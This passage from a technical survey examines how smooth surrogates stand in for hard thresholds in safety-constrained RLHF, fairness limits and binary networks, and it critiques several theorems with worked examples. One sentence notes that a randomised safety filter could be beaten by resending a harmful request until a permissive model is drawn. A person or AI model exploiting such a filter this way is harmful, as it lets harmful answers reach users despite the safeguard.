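Pandit and colleagues also use a rectifier but apply it after averaging. Their method, Certifiable Safe RLHF (CS-RLHF), maximises

E[R] − λ max(E[c] − d, 0),

where c is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, of the probability that an answer is harmful. The penalty stays at zero until the average exceeds d, so safe answers can still compensate for unsafe ones. Because c cannot fall below 0, each safe answer can offset only a limited amount.

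Pandit and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a limit on every answer would lead to "brittle max-violation optimization", in which the single worst answer determines the result. That objection applies to a penalty on the maximum violation. RePO penalises the average of max(C, 0), so one bad answer counts only in proportion to its probability, and the average reward rose slightly in both of its main runs. CS-RLHF itself switches to a penalty on each answer when it chooses among several finished answers. Pandit and colleagues note that this penalty is at least as strict, because

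E[max(c − d, 0)] ≥ max(E[c] − d, 0).

A better argument for limiting the average cost is that cost models make mistakes. A per-answer penalty applies to each harmless answer that the cost model wrongly scores above the threshold, and low scores on other answers can't offset the error.

#### What the theorem covers

CS-RLHF's theorem bounds the average cost. If rewards are at most R_max in absolute value and λ ≥ R_max/ε, the best solution has E[c] ≤ d + ε. The proof assumes the rewards are not negative on average. If they can range from −R_max to R_max, λ must be twice as large. The experiments used λ = 20, so with rewards between 0 and 10, the average cost could exceed the limit by up to 0.5, which is half the cost scale.

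The limit itself was loose. The settings list d as −0.4 and −0.5, but the minus signs probably follow Safe RLHF's convention of adding d, which makes the limit 0.4 or 0.5. By the factor-of-two bound from the earlier example, an average of 0.4 allows up to 80% of answers to score above 0.5. If the minus signs are literal, no average of numbers between 0 and 1 can meet the limit, so the penalty never switches off.

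Training may have been stricter than the formula, because it applies the rectifier to the average of each batch. Suppose the limit is 0.4 and 10% of answers are harmful, with c = 1 for those and c = 0 for the rest. The overall average of 0.1 meets the limit, but about 5% of batches of four contain at least two harmful answers and trigger the penalty. With a batch size of one, CS-RLHF's penalty is the same as a per-answer penalty.

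#### What the experiments compare

Pandit and colleagues varied the cost model and the training objective separately, then tested the results on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. WildGuard is an outside safety classifier:

| Cost model | Objective | Safe, human judges | Safe and helpful, human judges | Safe, WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Safe RLHF | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | CS-RLHF | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
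| CS-RLHF | Safe RLHF | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| CS-RLHF | CS-RLHF | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

The new objective adds 10.5 points of safety with the old cost model and 20.5 with the new one. These gains support using a fixed penalty instead of Safe RLHF's changing multiplier. They do not test the claim about brittleness, because both objectives limit the average cost rather than penalising individual answers.

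When the penalty size λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. At a fixed λ of 30, all the answers scored as safe, but many became much less helpful. Pandit and colleagues chose a λ of 20 by trying several values, rather than deriving it from the theorem.

### A statistical test of the average

An average measured during training may not hold for new prompts. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit, which adds a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. It then samples answers to the m reserved prompts and computes an upper bound on the true average cost:

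sample average + t · (standard deviation)/√m,

where t comes from Student's t distribution and depends on the allowed failure probability δ. If the bound is at or below the limit τ, HC-RLHF returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found". The probability of returning a model whose true average exceeds τ is then at most δ, provided that the sample average is normally distributed and users' prompts resemble the reserved ones.

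The guarantee does not limit how many answers are harmful. Suppose half of 4,000 test answers have a cost of −10 and the other half have a cost of +5. The average is −2.5 and the standard deviation is 7.5, so with δ = 0.1 the upper bound is about −2.35. The model passes with τ = 0, although half its answers violate the rule.

The test could count violations instead, because it runs after training and needs no gradient. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a version based on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any bounded quantity. For the indicator H(C), with 4,000 answers and δ = 0.1, this version adds 1.7 percentage points to the observed share of violations. If 3% of the test answers were over the threshold, the upper bound on the true share would be 4.7%.

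Counting harmful answers by the sign of their cost requires a zero point that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. Safe RLHF uses safety labels to set that point, but Chittepu and colleagues train the HC-RLHF cost model on rankings alone. Nothing in their loss places harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below, so even a correct guarantee that the average cost is below zero does not show whether a typical answer is harmful.

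In 30 trials with a small model and δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a model that broke the average limit. This result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 9.5% at 95% confidence, just under the 10% that δ allows. Chittepu and colleagues also ran HC-RLHF and Safe RLHF once at each of five values of the limit τ. HC-RLHF met all five limits, but Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4o-mini then compared answers to 100 prompts from two Llama 3.2-3B models, one trained with each method, and rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful on 46 prompts and Safe RLHF's on 29.

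Some of the same researchers later replaced the average with a comparison of the whole range of costs. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the costs of the new model and a reference model from lowest to highest, then subtracts the new model's cost from the reference model's at each rank. It counts negative differences as zero and requires the average to be at least κ, so it ignores how much worse the new model is at any rank. If the reference model's costs are half −1 and half +5, a new model with half −10 and half +8 scores 4.5 and passes for any κ up to that value, although its harmful answers are more harmful than the reference model's.

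## Fairness limits trained through surrogates

Research on fairness in automated decisions offers more systematic evidence on surrogate gaps than research on chatbots. A typical fairness rule limits how much the counts of yes-or-no decisions can differ between two groups of people. Designers train with a smooth curve in place of each decision, and can then count the actual decisions and compare the result with the limit they asked for. Several teams have done this with different surrogates on the same few public datasets.

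### Counting decisions by group

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants and approves those above a threshold. Let x be the score minus the threshold, so a positive x now means approval. Demographic parity requires the same approval rate in both groups, and the difference of demographic parity measures how far a model departs from it:

DDP = (average of H(x) in group A) − (average of H(x) in group B).

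If the bank approves 60 of 100 applicants in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, the DDP is 0.15. To meet a limit of 0.1, the bank has to change at least five decisions. Demographic parity doesn't depend on who would repay the loan. Equality of opportunity, another common rule, compares approval rates only among applicants who would repay, but it counts decisions in the same way.

Giving each person's decision its own variable, which must be 0 or 1, enforces the count exactly. Olfat and Aswani (2017), in *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines*, tried this with two commercial solvers and found it too slow for all but very small datasets.

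### A limit without a threshold

The simplest surrogate replaces H(x) with x, so the limit applies to the difference between the groups' average scores. Researchers also often limit the covariance between score and group membership, which is the same difference multiplied by a constant.

Take ten applicants in each group. In group A, six have x = 1 and four have x = −1. In group B, nine have x = −1 and one has x = 11. The bank approves six people in group A and one in group B, but both groups have an average score of 0.2:

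| Function averaged | Group A | Group B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| H(x), the true count | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| x | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| max(0, 1 + x), the hinge | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| σ(x) | 0.546 | 0.342 | 0.204 |
| σ(5x) | 0.599 | 0.106 | 0.493 |

Parity looks perfect under both the linear surrogate and the hinge, because one applicant far above the threshold offsets nine refusals. Average cost limits in chatbot training fail similarly when very safe answers offset harmful ones.

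*Too Relaxed to Be Fair* (Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg, 2020) proves that the linear surrogate also does not depend on where the threshold is. Adding a constant to every score shifts both averages equally, so their difference doesn't change. In the example, adding 2 to every score approves all twenty applicants, for a DDP of 0. Subtracting 2 approves only the applicant at 11, for a DDP of −0.1. The linear surrogate is zero in both cases. Olfat and Aswani had already noticed this. They wanted classifiers that are fair at every threshold, but they found the linear limit fairly weak and added a second limit, on the spread of the scores.

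This weakness can make the linear limit ineffective for complex models. Lohaus and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,000 people from Adult, a census dataset used to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Tightening the linear limit reduced the true DDP for simple models but had no effect on it for complex ones. They explain that a complex model can satisfy the limit by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, while leaving almost every decision the same.

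A one-sided bound is harder to use for a difference in approval rates than for a single violation rate. To guarantee that A's approval rate exceeds B's by at most 0.1, the surrogate has to overestimate A's rate and underestimate B's. A limit in the other direction requires the reverse. Lohaus and colleagues examined a method by Wu, Zhang and Wu that combines an upper and a lower bound on the DDP. On a two-dimensional toy dataset, no classifier could satisfy both bounds when the limit was 1.13 or less. Since the DDP cannot exceed 1, the method could guarantee only limits that every classifier already meets.

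### Which scores cause the gap

Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness*, write the surrogate gap as an identity. For any surrogate φ,

DDP − DDP_φ = (average of H(x) − φ(x) in A) − (average of H(x) − φ(x) in B),

where DDP_φ is the difference computed with φ in place of H. In the example with φ(x) = x, the average error is 0.4 in group A and −0.1 in group B, which gives the gap of 0.5. The applicant at x = 11 contributes 1.0 to the gap, and the other nineteen together contribute −0.5. If that score rose to 1,001, the contribution would be 100. With a sigmoid, no one's error exceeds one half, so a single person in a group of N can change the gap by at most 1/(2N).

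Real data contain such distant scores. Yao and colleagues trained classifiers on three datasets, comparing people by sex in Adult, by race in COMPAS (where the task is to predict which criminal defendants will reoffend within two years) and by age in Bank Marketing (where it is to predict which bank clients will open a term deposit). Using a box plot, they found unusually distant scores for 7.61% of people in Adult, 5.12% in COMPAS and 0.82% in Bank Marketing. Almost all of these scores were positive, so errors on the negative side could not cancel the errors they caused.

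### A bound for a steep sigmoid

Yao and colleagues recommend the surrogate σ(wx), where a larger w gives a steeper curve. Their theorem assumes that everyone's score is nearly saturated, meaning that σ(wx) is within γ of 0 or 1. If the surrogate difference is at most ε in absolute value, they conclude that

|DDP| ≤ ε/2 + γ.

This formula is correct for curves such as tanh(nx), which run from −1 to 1 and pass through the origin, as the proof requires. It is wrong for σ(wx), which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the sigmoid is 0.9 for everyone in group A and 0.1 for everyone in group B. Then γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, so the formula limits the DDP to 0.5. But the bank approves all of A and none of B, so the true DDP is 1. The identity above gives the correct bound for the sigmoid. Each person's error is at most γ, each group's average error is therefore at most γ, and the two averages differ by at most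 2γ, so

|DDP| ≤ ε + 2γ.

In the example, this gives exactly 1.

The assumption of near-saturation conflicts with the need for a gradient. To bring σ(wx) within 0.01 of its limit at a distance of 0.1 from the threshold, w must be at least about 46. When everyone is that close to saturation, the surrogate's slope is at most 4% of its peak value for each person. The bound is therefore tightest for models that training on the surrogate can barely change any more. Yao and colleagues also warn that a very large w weakens the gradients.

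A second theorem allows k people to be unsaturated, at the price of an extra term:

(k/2)(1/N_A + 1/N_B),

where N_A and N_B are the group sizes. The term depends heavily on the smaller group. Adult has 32,650 men and 16,192 women, so 1,000 unsaturated scores add about 0.05 to the bound. Bank Marketing has 39,210 people in one age group and only 1,978 in the other, and the same 1,000 scores add about 0.27. Yao and colleagues therefore suggest balancing the groups before training. When they did so by dropping or duplicating people, the models became fairer but sometimes less accurate.

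In their main experiment, Yao and colleagues trained linear classifiers with five surrogates on all three datasets. The steep sigmoid gave a smaller true DDP than the unbounded surrogates (linear, hinge and log-sigmoid), with less variation between runs and similar accuracy. It also improved on the plain sigmoid, σ(x), though less clearly. The experiment supports bounded surrogates but does not test the theorem, because Yao and colleagues added the surrogate to the loss as a penalty instead of requiring it to stay below a chosen ε.

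They also tried to remove the gap directly by multiplying group B's surrogate by a factor λ, updated during training so that the surrogate difference matches the true count. This made the unbounded surrogates fairer but sometimes made the bounded ones slightly less fair. The algorithm also drops the correction whenever λ is not positive, which would happen with the linear surrogate for the twenty applicants above, since they would need λ = −1.5.

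### Surrogates that are flat below the threshold

Some surrogates are exactly zero for everyone the model refuses. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, use

tanh(c · max(0, x)),

the clipped tanh that also appears in SADDER's soft gate. Kim, Ohn and colleagues (2022), in *SLIDE*, use a straight ramp instead. Their surrogate is 0 for x ≤ 0, rises as x/τ up to x = τ, and is 1 beyond that.

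For the twenty applicants above and any τ up to 1, SLIDE gives the true DDP of 0.5. Its errors come only from scores just above the threshold. If the six approved applicants in group A move from x = 1 to x = τ/6, each counts as one sixth of an approval. Group A then has the same surrogate rate as group B, so the surrogate difference is zero although no decision has changed. In the earlier example, the same kind of bunching let 18 violations in 100 pass a 10% limit, and it can still happen with a smaller τ.

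Both surrogates have zero slope at a refused applicant's score, so the fairness term can lower approved scores in the favoured group but cannot directly raise refused scores in the other group. Refused scores change only through the ordinary loss or as a side effect of adjusting approved scores, since the model uses the same weights for everyone.

Kim and colleagues call a training method fairness-consistent if, for every δ > 0, the probability that the trained model's true unfairness is at most α + δ approaches 1 as the dataset grows, where α is the requested limit. They prove that training with SLIDE is fairness-consistent and that the trained model's error approaches the lowest possible under the true limit. More data alone cannot correct the count of scores between 0 and τ, so τ has to shrink as the dataset grows. Consistency therefore does not bound how far a model trained on 5,000 people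 with τ = 0.1 may exceed its limit.

The hinge is consistent as a classification loss, meaning that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best classifier. This works because only the sign of the final score matters in classification. In a fairness limit, the size of the surrogate matters too, and the hinge keeps growing with distance. Kim and colleagues illustrated this with a two-weight linear model and a rule that similar people should get similar scores. They compared the set of weights that the true rule allows with the set that each surrogate allows, after choosing the best limit for each surrogate. The two sets stayed close for SLIDE with τ = 0.01 and 0.1, but moved further apart for the hinge as the rule became looser.

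### Requested and achieved limits

Khatti, Robinson and Curtis (2025), in *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates*, measured how closely the final decisions match a requested limit. Their main rule requires disparate impact, the ratio of the lower approval rate to the higher one, to be at least δ. US employment law uses a guideline of δ = 0.8, known as the four-fifths rule. Approval rates of 60% and 45% fail it because their ratio is 0.75.

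Khatti and colleagues used two datasets. Law has 20,798 records from a study of bar exam results, with race as the protected attribute, and Adult has 32,561 records, with gender as the protected attribute. They trained a linear model on Law and a model with two hidden layers on Adult. They imposed the rule on the surrogate as a hard constraint during training, then counted the actual decisions to find the ratio achieved.

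One surrogate was the sigmoid. The other, which they call the smoothed step, starts from a ramp that rises from 0 at x = −0.5 to 1 at x = 0.5, and rounds its corners with the approximation

max(x, 0) ≈ ½(x + √(x² + μ)).

The slope of the right-hand side is the square-root curve in its 0/1 form, with ε² = μ.

Without scaling, the sigmoid missed the requested ratios by a wide margin, while the smoothed step came close to them. The range of the scores explains much of the difference. The models' outputs lie between 0 and 1, so with a threshold of one half, x lies between −0.5 and 0.5. On that range, σ(x) only runs from 0.378 to 0.622, while the smoothed step covers almost the full range from 0 to 1. Suppose a model gives 30% of men a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0. Its surrogate approval rates under the sigmoid are 0.451 for men and 0.378 for women. Their ratio is 0.84, which passes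 the four-fifths rule, although the model approves no women and the true ratio is 0. No model can have a sigmoid surrogate ratio below 0.607, so requesting δ = 0.6 has no effect.

Khatti and colleagues then multiplied x by 50 inside both surrogates. The sigmoid became σ(50x), or tanh(nx) with n = 25 in the −1/+1 form. The requested and achieved ratios now matched closely for both surrogates on both datasets. This match is informative only where the limit affects the model, which it began to do at about the ratios already present in the training labels, 0.78 for Law and 0.36 for Adult.

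The steeper curves did not make training noticeably harder. One likely reason is that each constraint averages over thousands of people, some of whom are always near the threshold, while the ordinary prediction loss moves the scores of the others. A safety limit based on a few dozen examples may not have this advantage. The smoothed step did take longer to train on Adult, averaging 380 minutes per run on a laptop, compared with 217 for the sigmoid.

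Khatti and colleagues also imposed a second fairness limit, which they call equal impact, on its own and together with disparate impact. The table compares the resulting accuracy with that of the better trivial rule, which approves everyone in Law and refuses everyone in Adult:

| Dataset | δ | Disparate impact limit only | Both limits | Trivial rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.8 | 90.1% | 90.1% | 89.1% |
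| Law | 0.9 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.1% |
| Adult | 0.8 | 81.4% | 75.7% | 75.6% |
| Adult | 0.9 | 80.8% | 75.7% | 75.6% |

Giving everyone the same decision satisfies the disparate impact rule exactly. The Law models are only about one percentage point more accurate than this, and the Adult model trained with both limits is hardly more accurate than refusing everyone. A classifier can therefore closely match the requested fairness and still be nearly useless.

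The surrogate also matched the true measure less closely for equal impact. When Khatti and colleagues imposed only that limit on Law with δ = 0.8, the surrogate was exactly at the limit but the true measure was 0.17 inside it, so the surrogate had made the rule stricter than requested.

Their theoretical bound for the sigmoid, ε + γ, has a mistake similar to the one in Yao and colleagues' theorem. In the example with sigmoid values of 0.9 and 0.1, the bound is 0.9, but the true difference is 1, so the bound should also be ε + 2γ.

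### Using the true count to set the multiplier

Training needs slopes to adjust the model's weights, but it needs only a number to decide how strongly to enforce a limit. Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, therefore use the surrogate for the weights and the true count for the multiplier. Let g(w) be the true DDP minus its limit, and g̃(w) the same quantity computed with a surrogate. In simplified form, training alternates two steps:

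w ← w − γ∇[L(w) + λg̃(w)],

λ ← max(0, λ + ηg(w)),

where L is the ordinary loss, and γ and η are now step sizes. Cotter and colleagues call the method the proxy-Lagrangian.

Suppose the limit is 0.25 in the example with twenty applicants. With σ(x), the surrogate difference is 0.204 and the true difference is 0.5. If the multiplier were updated from the surrogate, it would fall, because 0.204 is within the limit. When it is updated from the true count, it rises by 0.25η at every step until enough decisions change. If the surrogate instead overstates the difference, the multiplier stops growing once the true count meets the limit, which avoids an unnecessary loss of accuracy.

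The surrogate still has to move the weights in a useful direction. With the linear surrogate, a larger multiplier can move the applicant from x = 11 to x = 21, which lowers the surrogate difference by 1 without changing any decision.

The method applies to any limit on the share of yes-or-no decisions, which Cotter and colleagues call a rate constraint. They suggest, for example, requiring high accuracy on a small set of "egregious examples" that a classifier must not get wrong. A safety filter could use the same kind of constraint to limit the share of known attacks it lets through and the share of harmless requests it refuses.

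#### A guarantee for a mixture of models

Cotter and colleagues treat training as a game in which one player picks the weights and the other picks the multipliers. With an ordinary Lagrangian, both players use the same function, and one player's gain is the other's loss. In a convex problem, the game settles on a single solution, but in a non-convex one, such as training a neural network, there may be no stable pair of choices. Training can then swing between models that break the limit and models that are too strict.

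Using two different functions makes the game even harder to solve, and finding a standard equilibrium becomes computationally intractable in general. Cotter and colleagues prove that a weaker kind of equilibrium is enough if the multipliers have low "swap regret", meaning that replacing every use of one choice with some other choice would have gained little in hindsight. The simple update for λ above does not ensure low swap regret, so the version with the guarantee uses a more complex update.

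The resulting classifier is approximately optimal and approximately meets the true limits, but only on average over a random mixture of models. Meeting m limits takes at most m + 1 models. Limiting the DDP in both directions counts as two limits, so it takes at most three models. If one model has a DDP of 0.3 and another has −0.1, choosing between them with equal probability gives an average of 0.1. The mixture therefore meets a limit of 0.1, even though the first model alone exceeds it.

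Two applicants with identical records can then receive different decisions because the system happened to draw different models. In a safety filter, a user could send the same harmful request repeatedly until the system draws the more permissive model. Cotter and colleagues also tested versions that return a single model, but these have no guarantee.

The proof assumes an optimiser that comes close to the best possible weights in every round, but in practice Cotter and colleagues use stochastic gradient descent. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (2018) gives a convergence result for a gradient-based version. The result requires the loss and the surrogate limits, but not the true limits, to be convex in the weights, which rules out most neural networks.

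#### A search that returns one model

SearchFair, a method by Lohaus and colleagues, uses the true count in a simpler way. It trains a classifier with a fixed multiplier on a convex surrogate, counts the actual decisions, and adjusts the multiplier. If a multiplier of 0 favours one group and a multiplier of 1 favours the other, some value in between gives a DDP of zero, as long as the DDP changes continuously with the multiplier. Lohaus and colleagues prove that it does under conditions that include a strongly convex training problem. Ten halvings of the interval locate the multiplier to within about 0.001, and the result is a single model rather than a mixture.

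Experiments on six datasets, each repeated ten times, compared SearchFair with the proxy-Lagrangian method and two linear surrogates. SearchFair always brought the unfairness close to zero, and only the proxy-Lagrangian method matched it. The linear surrogates did reasonably well on Adult with simple models but usually became less fair with complex ones. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, they gave little or no improvement with either type of model. The fairer methods sometimes made slightly more errors, and on Adult every method that achieved demographic parity did so by giving almost everyone the same decision.

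## Networks trained soft and deployed hard

In the fairness experiments, the threshold came after the model, so restoring the hard rule did not change the scores. Some networks also have thresholds inside them. When deployed, their internal units must output single bits, because a database or a chip needs bits, and later units take those bits as input. Hardening such a network, which means replacing every internal curve with its hard version, therefore changes the scores. Researchers can measure the damage by running the same trained weights in both soft and hard form.

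### Sharpening tanh in stages

Image search engines can store a short binary code for each picture, since comparing bits is fast. *HashNet* (Cao, Long and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to produce such codes. The network computes K real numbers z for each image, and their signs form the code. Two codes h₁ and h₂ differ in (K − h₁·h₂)/2 places, so training raises the dot product h₁·h₂ for similar images and lowers it for dissimilar ones.

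During training, tanh(βz) takes the place of the sign, and β follows a schedule:

1 = β₀ < β₁ < … < β_m = ∞.

Each stage trains the network to convergence at one value of β, and the next stage starts from the resulting weights. Cao and colleagues used m = 10. The sign function's gradient is zero wherever it is defined, so only stages with a finite β can change the weights.

Raising β has the same effect as multiplying the last layer's weights by β, so a network with a fixed tanh could in principle learn the same sharpening, but the schedule forces it. The early stages matter most for bits far on the wrong side of zero, because a sharp tanh has almost no slope there. The later stages mostly push bits that are still near zero away from it.

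Cao and colleagues compared this schedule with training on plain tanh(z) throughout, applying the sign at the end in both cases. The table gives mean average precision, which measures how highly the relevant images rank in the search results, averaged over four code lengths:

| Dataset | Rising β, then sign | Plain tanh, then sign | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 62.1% | 54.0% | 8.1 points |
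| NUS-WIDE | 69.7% | 68.3% | 1.4 points |
| MS COCO | 71.8% | 68.8% | 3.0 points |

Both columns describe the hard codes, so the difference between them shows how much sharpening improved the deployed system, not how much performance was lost by applying the sign function. Part of the gain may come from training for ten rounds instead of one.

Cao and colleagues plotted the training loss before and after hardening to show how much the sign itself adds. The two curves met by the end of training for HashNet but stayed far apart for DHN, an earlier method that only penalises values far from ±1. Before the sign was applied, DHN's values had magnitudes across the whole interval from 0 to 1, and the sign distorts those near zero the most.

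Cao and colleagues also offer a convergence proof in two parts. Changing β between stages leaves the hard loss unchanged, because tanh(βz) has the same sign for every β. Within a stage, they state that the hard loss falls as gradient descent reduces the smooth loss. But the proof of this second part adjusts the codes of one pair of images directly and shows only that this pair's hard loss does not rise. Each image belongs to many pairs. Suppose a bit is at 0.1 for image A and at 0.9 for images B, C and D, and A should differ from B but match C and D. A large enough step on the pair A and B pushes A below zero, which corrects one pair and breaks two. In a real network the images also share weights, so the step moves other codes too. The evidence that the method converges therefore comes from the plotted loss.

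*Learning Programs as Neural Networks for Generalization and Reuse* (2026) makes the same transition by blending instead of sharpening. Its units output

α · hard(z) + (1 − α) · tanh(z),

and α rises to 1 over the first 20,000 updates. The gradient uses the slope of tanh(z) throughout, so it never narrows as HashNet's does. Once α reaches 1, the outputs are fully hard and only the gradient is smooth, which makes the method a straight-through estimator.

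### What the straight-through estimator computes

Binary networks restrict their units' outputs, and often their weights, to +1 and −1. BinaryNet, an early example that Cao and colleagues describe, uses the sign in the forward pass and the slope of the "hard tanh", a straight ramp from −1 to 1, in the backward pass. For a unit with input a and output h:

forward: h = sgn(a)

backward: ∂L/∂a = ∂L/∂h if |a| ≤ 1, and 0 otherwise.

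The original version, by Bengio and colleagues, has no such window and passes the gradient back unchanged for every a. They also tried multiplying the gradient by the slope of a sigmoid, but got better results without that factor.

A nonzero straight-through gradient is better understood as an estimate of how the loss would change if a unit flipped, since the deployed network's true gradient is zero almost everywhere. For a unit with outputs 0 and 1, flipping from 0 to 1 changes the loss by L(1) − L(0), but the estimator uses the slope L′(h) at the current output instead. The estimate is exact if L is linear in h, as it was for the gate with two fixed losses.

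When L is curved, the guess can point the wrong way. Suppose 40% of annotators would block a certain answer, and the loss is (h − 0.4)², where h = 1 means "block". The loss is 0.16 if the gate allows the answer and 0.36 if it blocks it, so the hard gate should allow it. At h = 0 the slope is −0.8, so training raises the score. Once the score crosses the threshold, the slope is +1.2, so training lowers it. With a fixed step size the score keeps crossing the threshold, and in the long run the gate blocks at 40% of the steps. A smooth gate would also settle at 0.4, but as a fixed value of h. The hard gate's deployed decision depends on the step at which training stops, and 40% of the time that decision is to block, which has the higher loss.

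More layers add another source of error. Bengio and colleagues say the estimate has the right sign for a single layer, which is true if the loss slopes the same way at both outputs, but they do not claim this for deeper networks. Take a unit h that feeds two later units, u with input 10 + 3h and v with input 0.5 − h. The loss is the number of later units that are on. Switching h on leaves u on and turns v off, so the loss falls from 2 to 1. The estimate without a window adds the two weights, 3 − 1 = +2, so training pushes h off. BinaryNet's window removes u's contribution because u's input is far outside the range from −1 to 1. This leaves −1, which has the right sign. But the window also gives no gradient to a unit whose own input lies outside it, however wrong that unit's output is.

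#### When it works

*A Principled Bayesian Framework for Training Binary and Spiking Neural Networks* partly explains when the estimator can be trusted. It shows that if the backward slope comes from the cumulative distribution of some noise, the estimator approximates the true gradient of a network with that noise added before each threshold. The approximation treats the effect of a flip as linear, so it should be most accurate when flipping one unit changes the later computation only slightly. This is often true in a wide network but rarely true of a final safety gate, where one flip replaces the whole answer.

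The estimator mostly works well in practice. *Exact Discrete Stochastic Simulation with Deep-Learning-Scale Gradient Optimization* (2026) applies it to simulations in which one reaction happens at a time. The forward pass simulates real, whole reactions, and the gradients, though biased, were effective in every application tried. *MuProp* (2015) notes the estimator's low variance but reports that the unbiased MuProp method did significantly better on certain tasks.

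Sornwanee removes the bias differently, by drawing a random hard decision, evaluating the loss once, and multiplying it by a factor that is zero at the threshold. The product doesn't jump when the decision flips, so software can differentiate it. The method chooses the factor so that the average slope is correct.

### Sixteen gates in one node

A deployed logic gate network consists entirely of Boolean operations such as AND and OR, which take very little computation. Each node takes two bits, usually from randomly chosen nodes in the previous layer. Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate assigns 0 or 1 to each, so training has to choose among 2⁴ = 16 possible gates for every node.

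The choice has no gradient, so each node starts as a mixture. It holds 16 trainable numbers z₁ to z₁₆ and outputs

Σ w_i g_i(a, b), where w_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ).

Each g_i is a smooth version of a gate, such as a·b for AND, and the temperature τ sets how concentrated the weights are. After training, each node keeps only its highest-weighted gate. The last layer has one group of nodes per class, and the network predicts the class whose group contains the most 1s.

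Suppose a node has weights of 40% on AND, 30% on OR and 30% on XOR (which outputs 1 if exactly one input is 1). For the inputs 1 and 0, the mixture outputs 0.6. The hardened node keeps AND and outputs 0, although 60% of the weight was on gates that output 1. Kim (2026), in *Align Forward, Adapt Backward*, proves that hardening changes a node's output by at most

(1 − weight of the chosen gate) × (largest difference between it and another gate),

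and this example reaches that limit. Kim calls the underlying behaviour hedging, since a mixture can achieve a low loss even if none of its gates would do so alone.

#### Measuring and closing the gap

Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, measured what hardening costs on standard image collections. These results are for six-layer networks trained as mixtures, averaged over five runs:

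| Dataset | Loss of accuracy on training images | Soft test accuracy | Hard test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.0 points | 98.33% | 98.16% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.85 points | 90.37% | 90.00% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 0.0 points | 52.04% | 50.72% |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 3.05 points | 23.86% | 23.10% |

On CIFAR-10, the hard form of the network was 1.3 points less accurate than the soft form on new images. Testing on the training data alone would not have shown this gap, because both forms classified every training image correctly.

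To close it, Yousefi and colleagues add random "Gumbel" noise to the 16 numbers at each step and run only the gate with the highest total. With this noise, each gate runs with probability equal to its weight at τ = 1. The backward pass uses the slope of the noisy mixture. On CIFAR-10, with 12 layers of 256,000 nodes, the method cut the gap by 98%. It also reached the mixture network's best hard accuracy 4.5 times sooner, although each step took about 5% longer. That best accuracy comes from a 48-hour run, and the mixture network was still improving when the run ended. By the study's entropy measure, 49.81% of the mixture network's nodes had no clear choice of gate after training, compared with none under the new method.

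Yousefi and colleagues compared networks of 6, 8, 10 and 12 layers. Under ordinary training, the mixture networks' gap grew with depth and took longer to shrink. Training with noise and a hard forward pass kept the gap small at every depth.

#### Noise or the hard forward pass

Yousefi and colleagues explain the improvement mainly through the noise. Averaging the loss over the noise adds a penalty of approximately

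(π²/12τ²) · tr(H),

where π is the usual 3.14 and tr(H) adds up the loss's second derivatives, a measure of how sharply it curves. A flatter loss should suffer less when hardening moves the weights.

Kim tested the two ingredients separately on six-layer networks and black-and-white MNIST images. With τ = 2, the largest gap during training was:

| Forward pass | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
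| Mixture | 24% | 40% |
| One hard gate | 0% | 1.1% |

Here the noise widened the mixture's gap, and running a single gate eliminated the gap. Yousefi and colleagues had found that noise alone helped somewhat on CIFAR-10 with 12 layers, so its effect probably depends on the task. In both studies the gap was smaller with the hard forward pass than with noise alone, because the hard pass already runs the deployed gate during training.

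The practical problem is smaller than the peak figures suggest. By the end of training, the mixtures' gaps had shrunk to 0.6% without noise and 2.1% with it, and at τ = 1 the gap for the mixture without noise never exceeded 0.1%. Closing the gap also did not produce a better deployed network. At the least favourable temperature, the noise-free mixture reached 97.2% after hardening, and the noise-free hard method reached 97.1%. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 50.7% and 50.9%, respectively.

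The backward pass still needs care. The gradient for gate j in Kim's analysis is

∂L/∂z_j = (δ/τ) · w_j · (g_j − mixture),

where δ is the slope of the loss at the node's output. A gate gains weight if its output would lower the loss compared with the mixture's. When τ is very low, one gate has nearly all the weight, so its output equals the mixture's and its gradient vanishes, while the others have almost no weight and hardly move either. Adding noise makes this worse, because training then reinforces whichever gate the noise happened to pick. At τ = 0.05, accuracy with noise and a hard forward pass collapsed from about 98% to about 50%.

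A hard forward pass lets τ change in the backward pass without affecting which gate runs. Kim's remedy, CAGE, starts with a high τ and lowers it as the nodes' gate selections become more certain. This raised the hard method's worst CIFAR-10 accuracy from 50.9% to 57.6%. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) likewise uses a low temperature forward and a high one backward, so that gradients reach gates that would otherwise never receive one. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) extends the hard forward pass to the wiring, so that training also determines which earlier nodes feed each gate.

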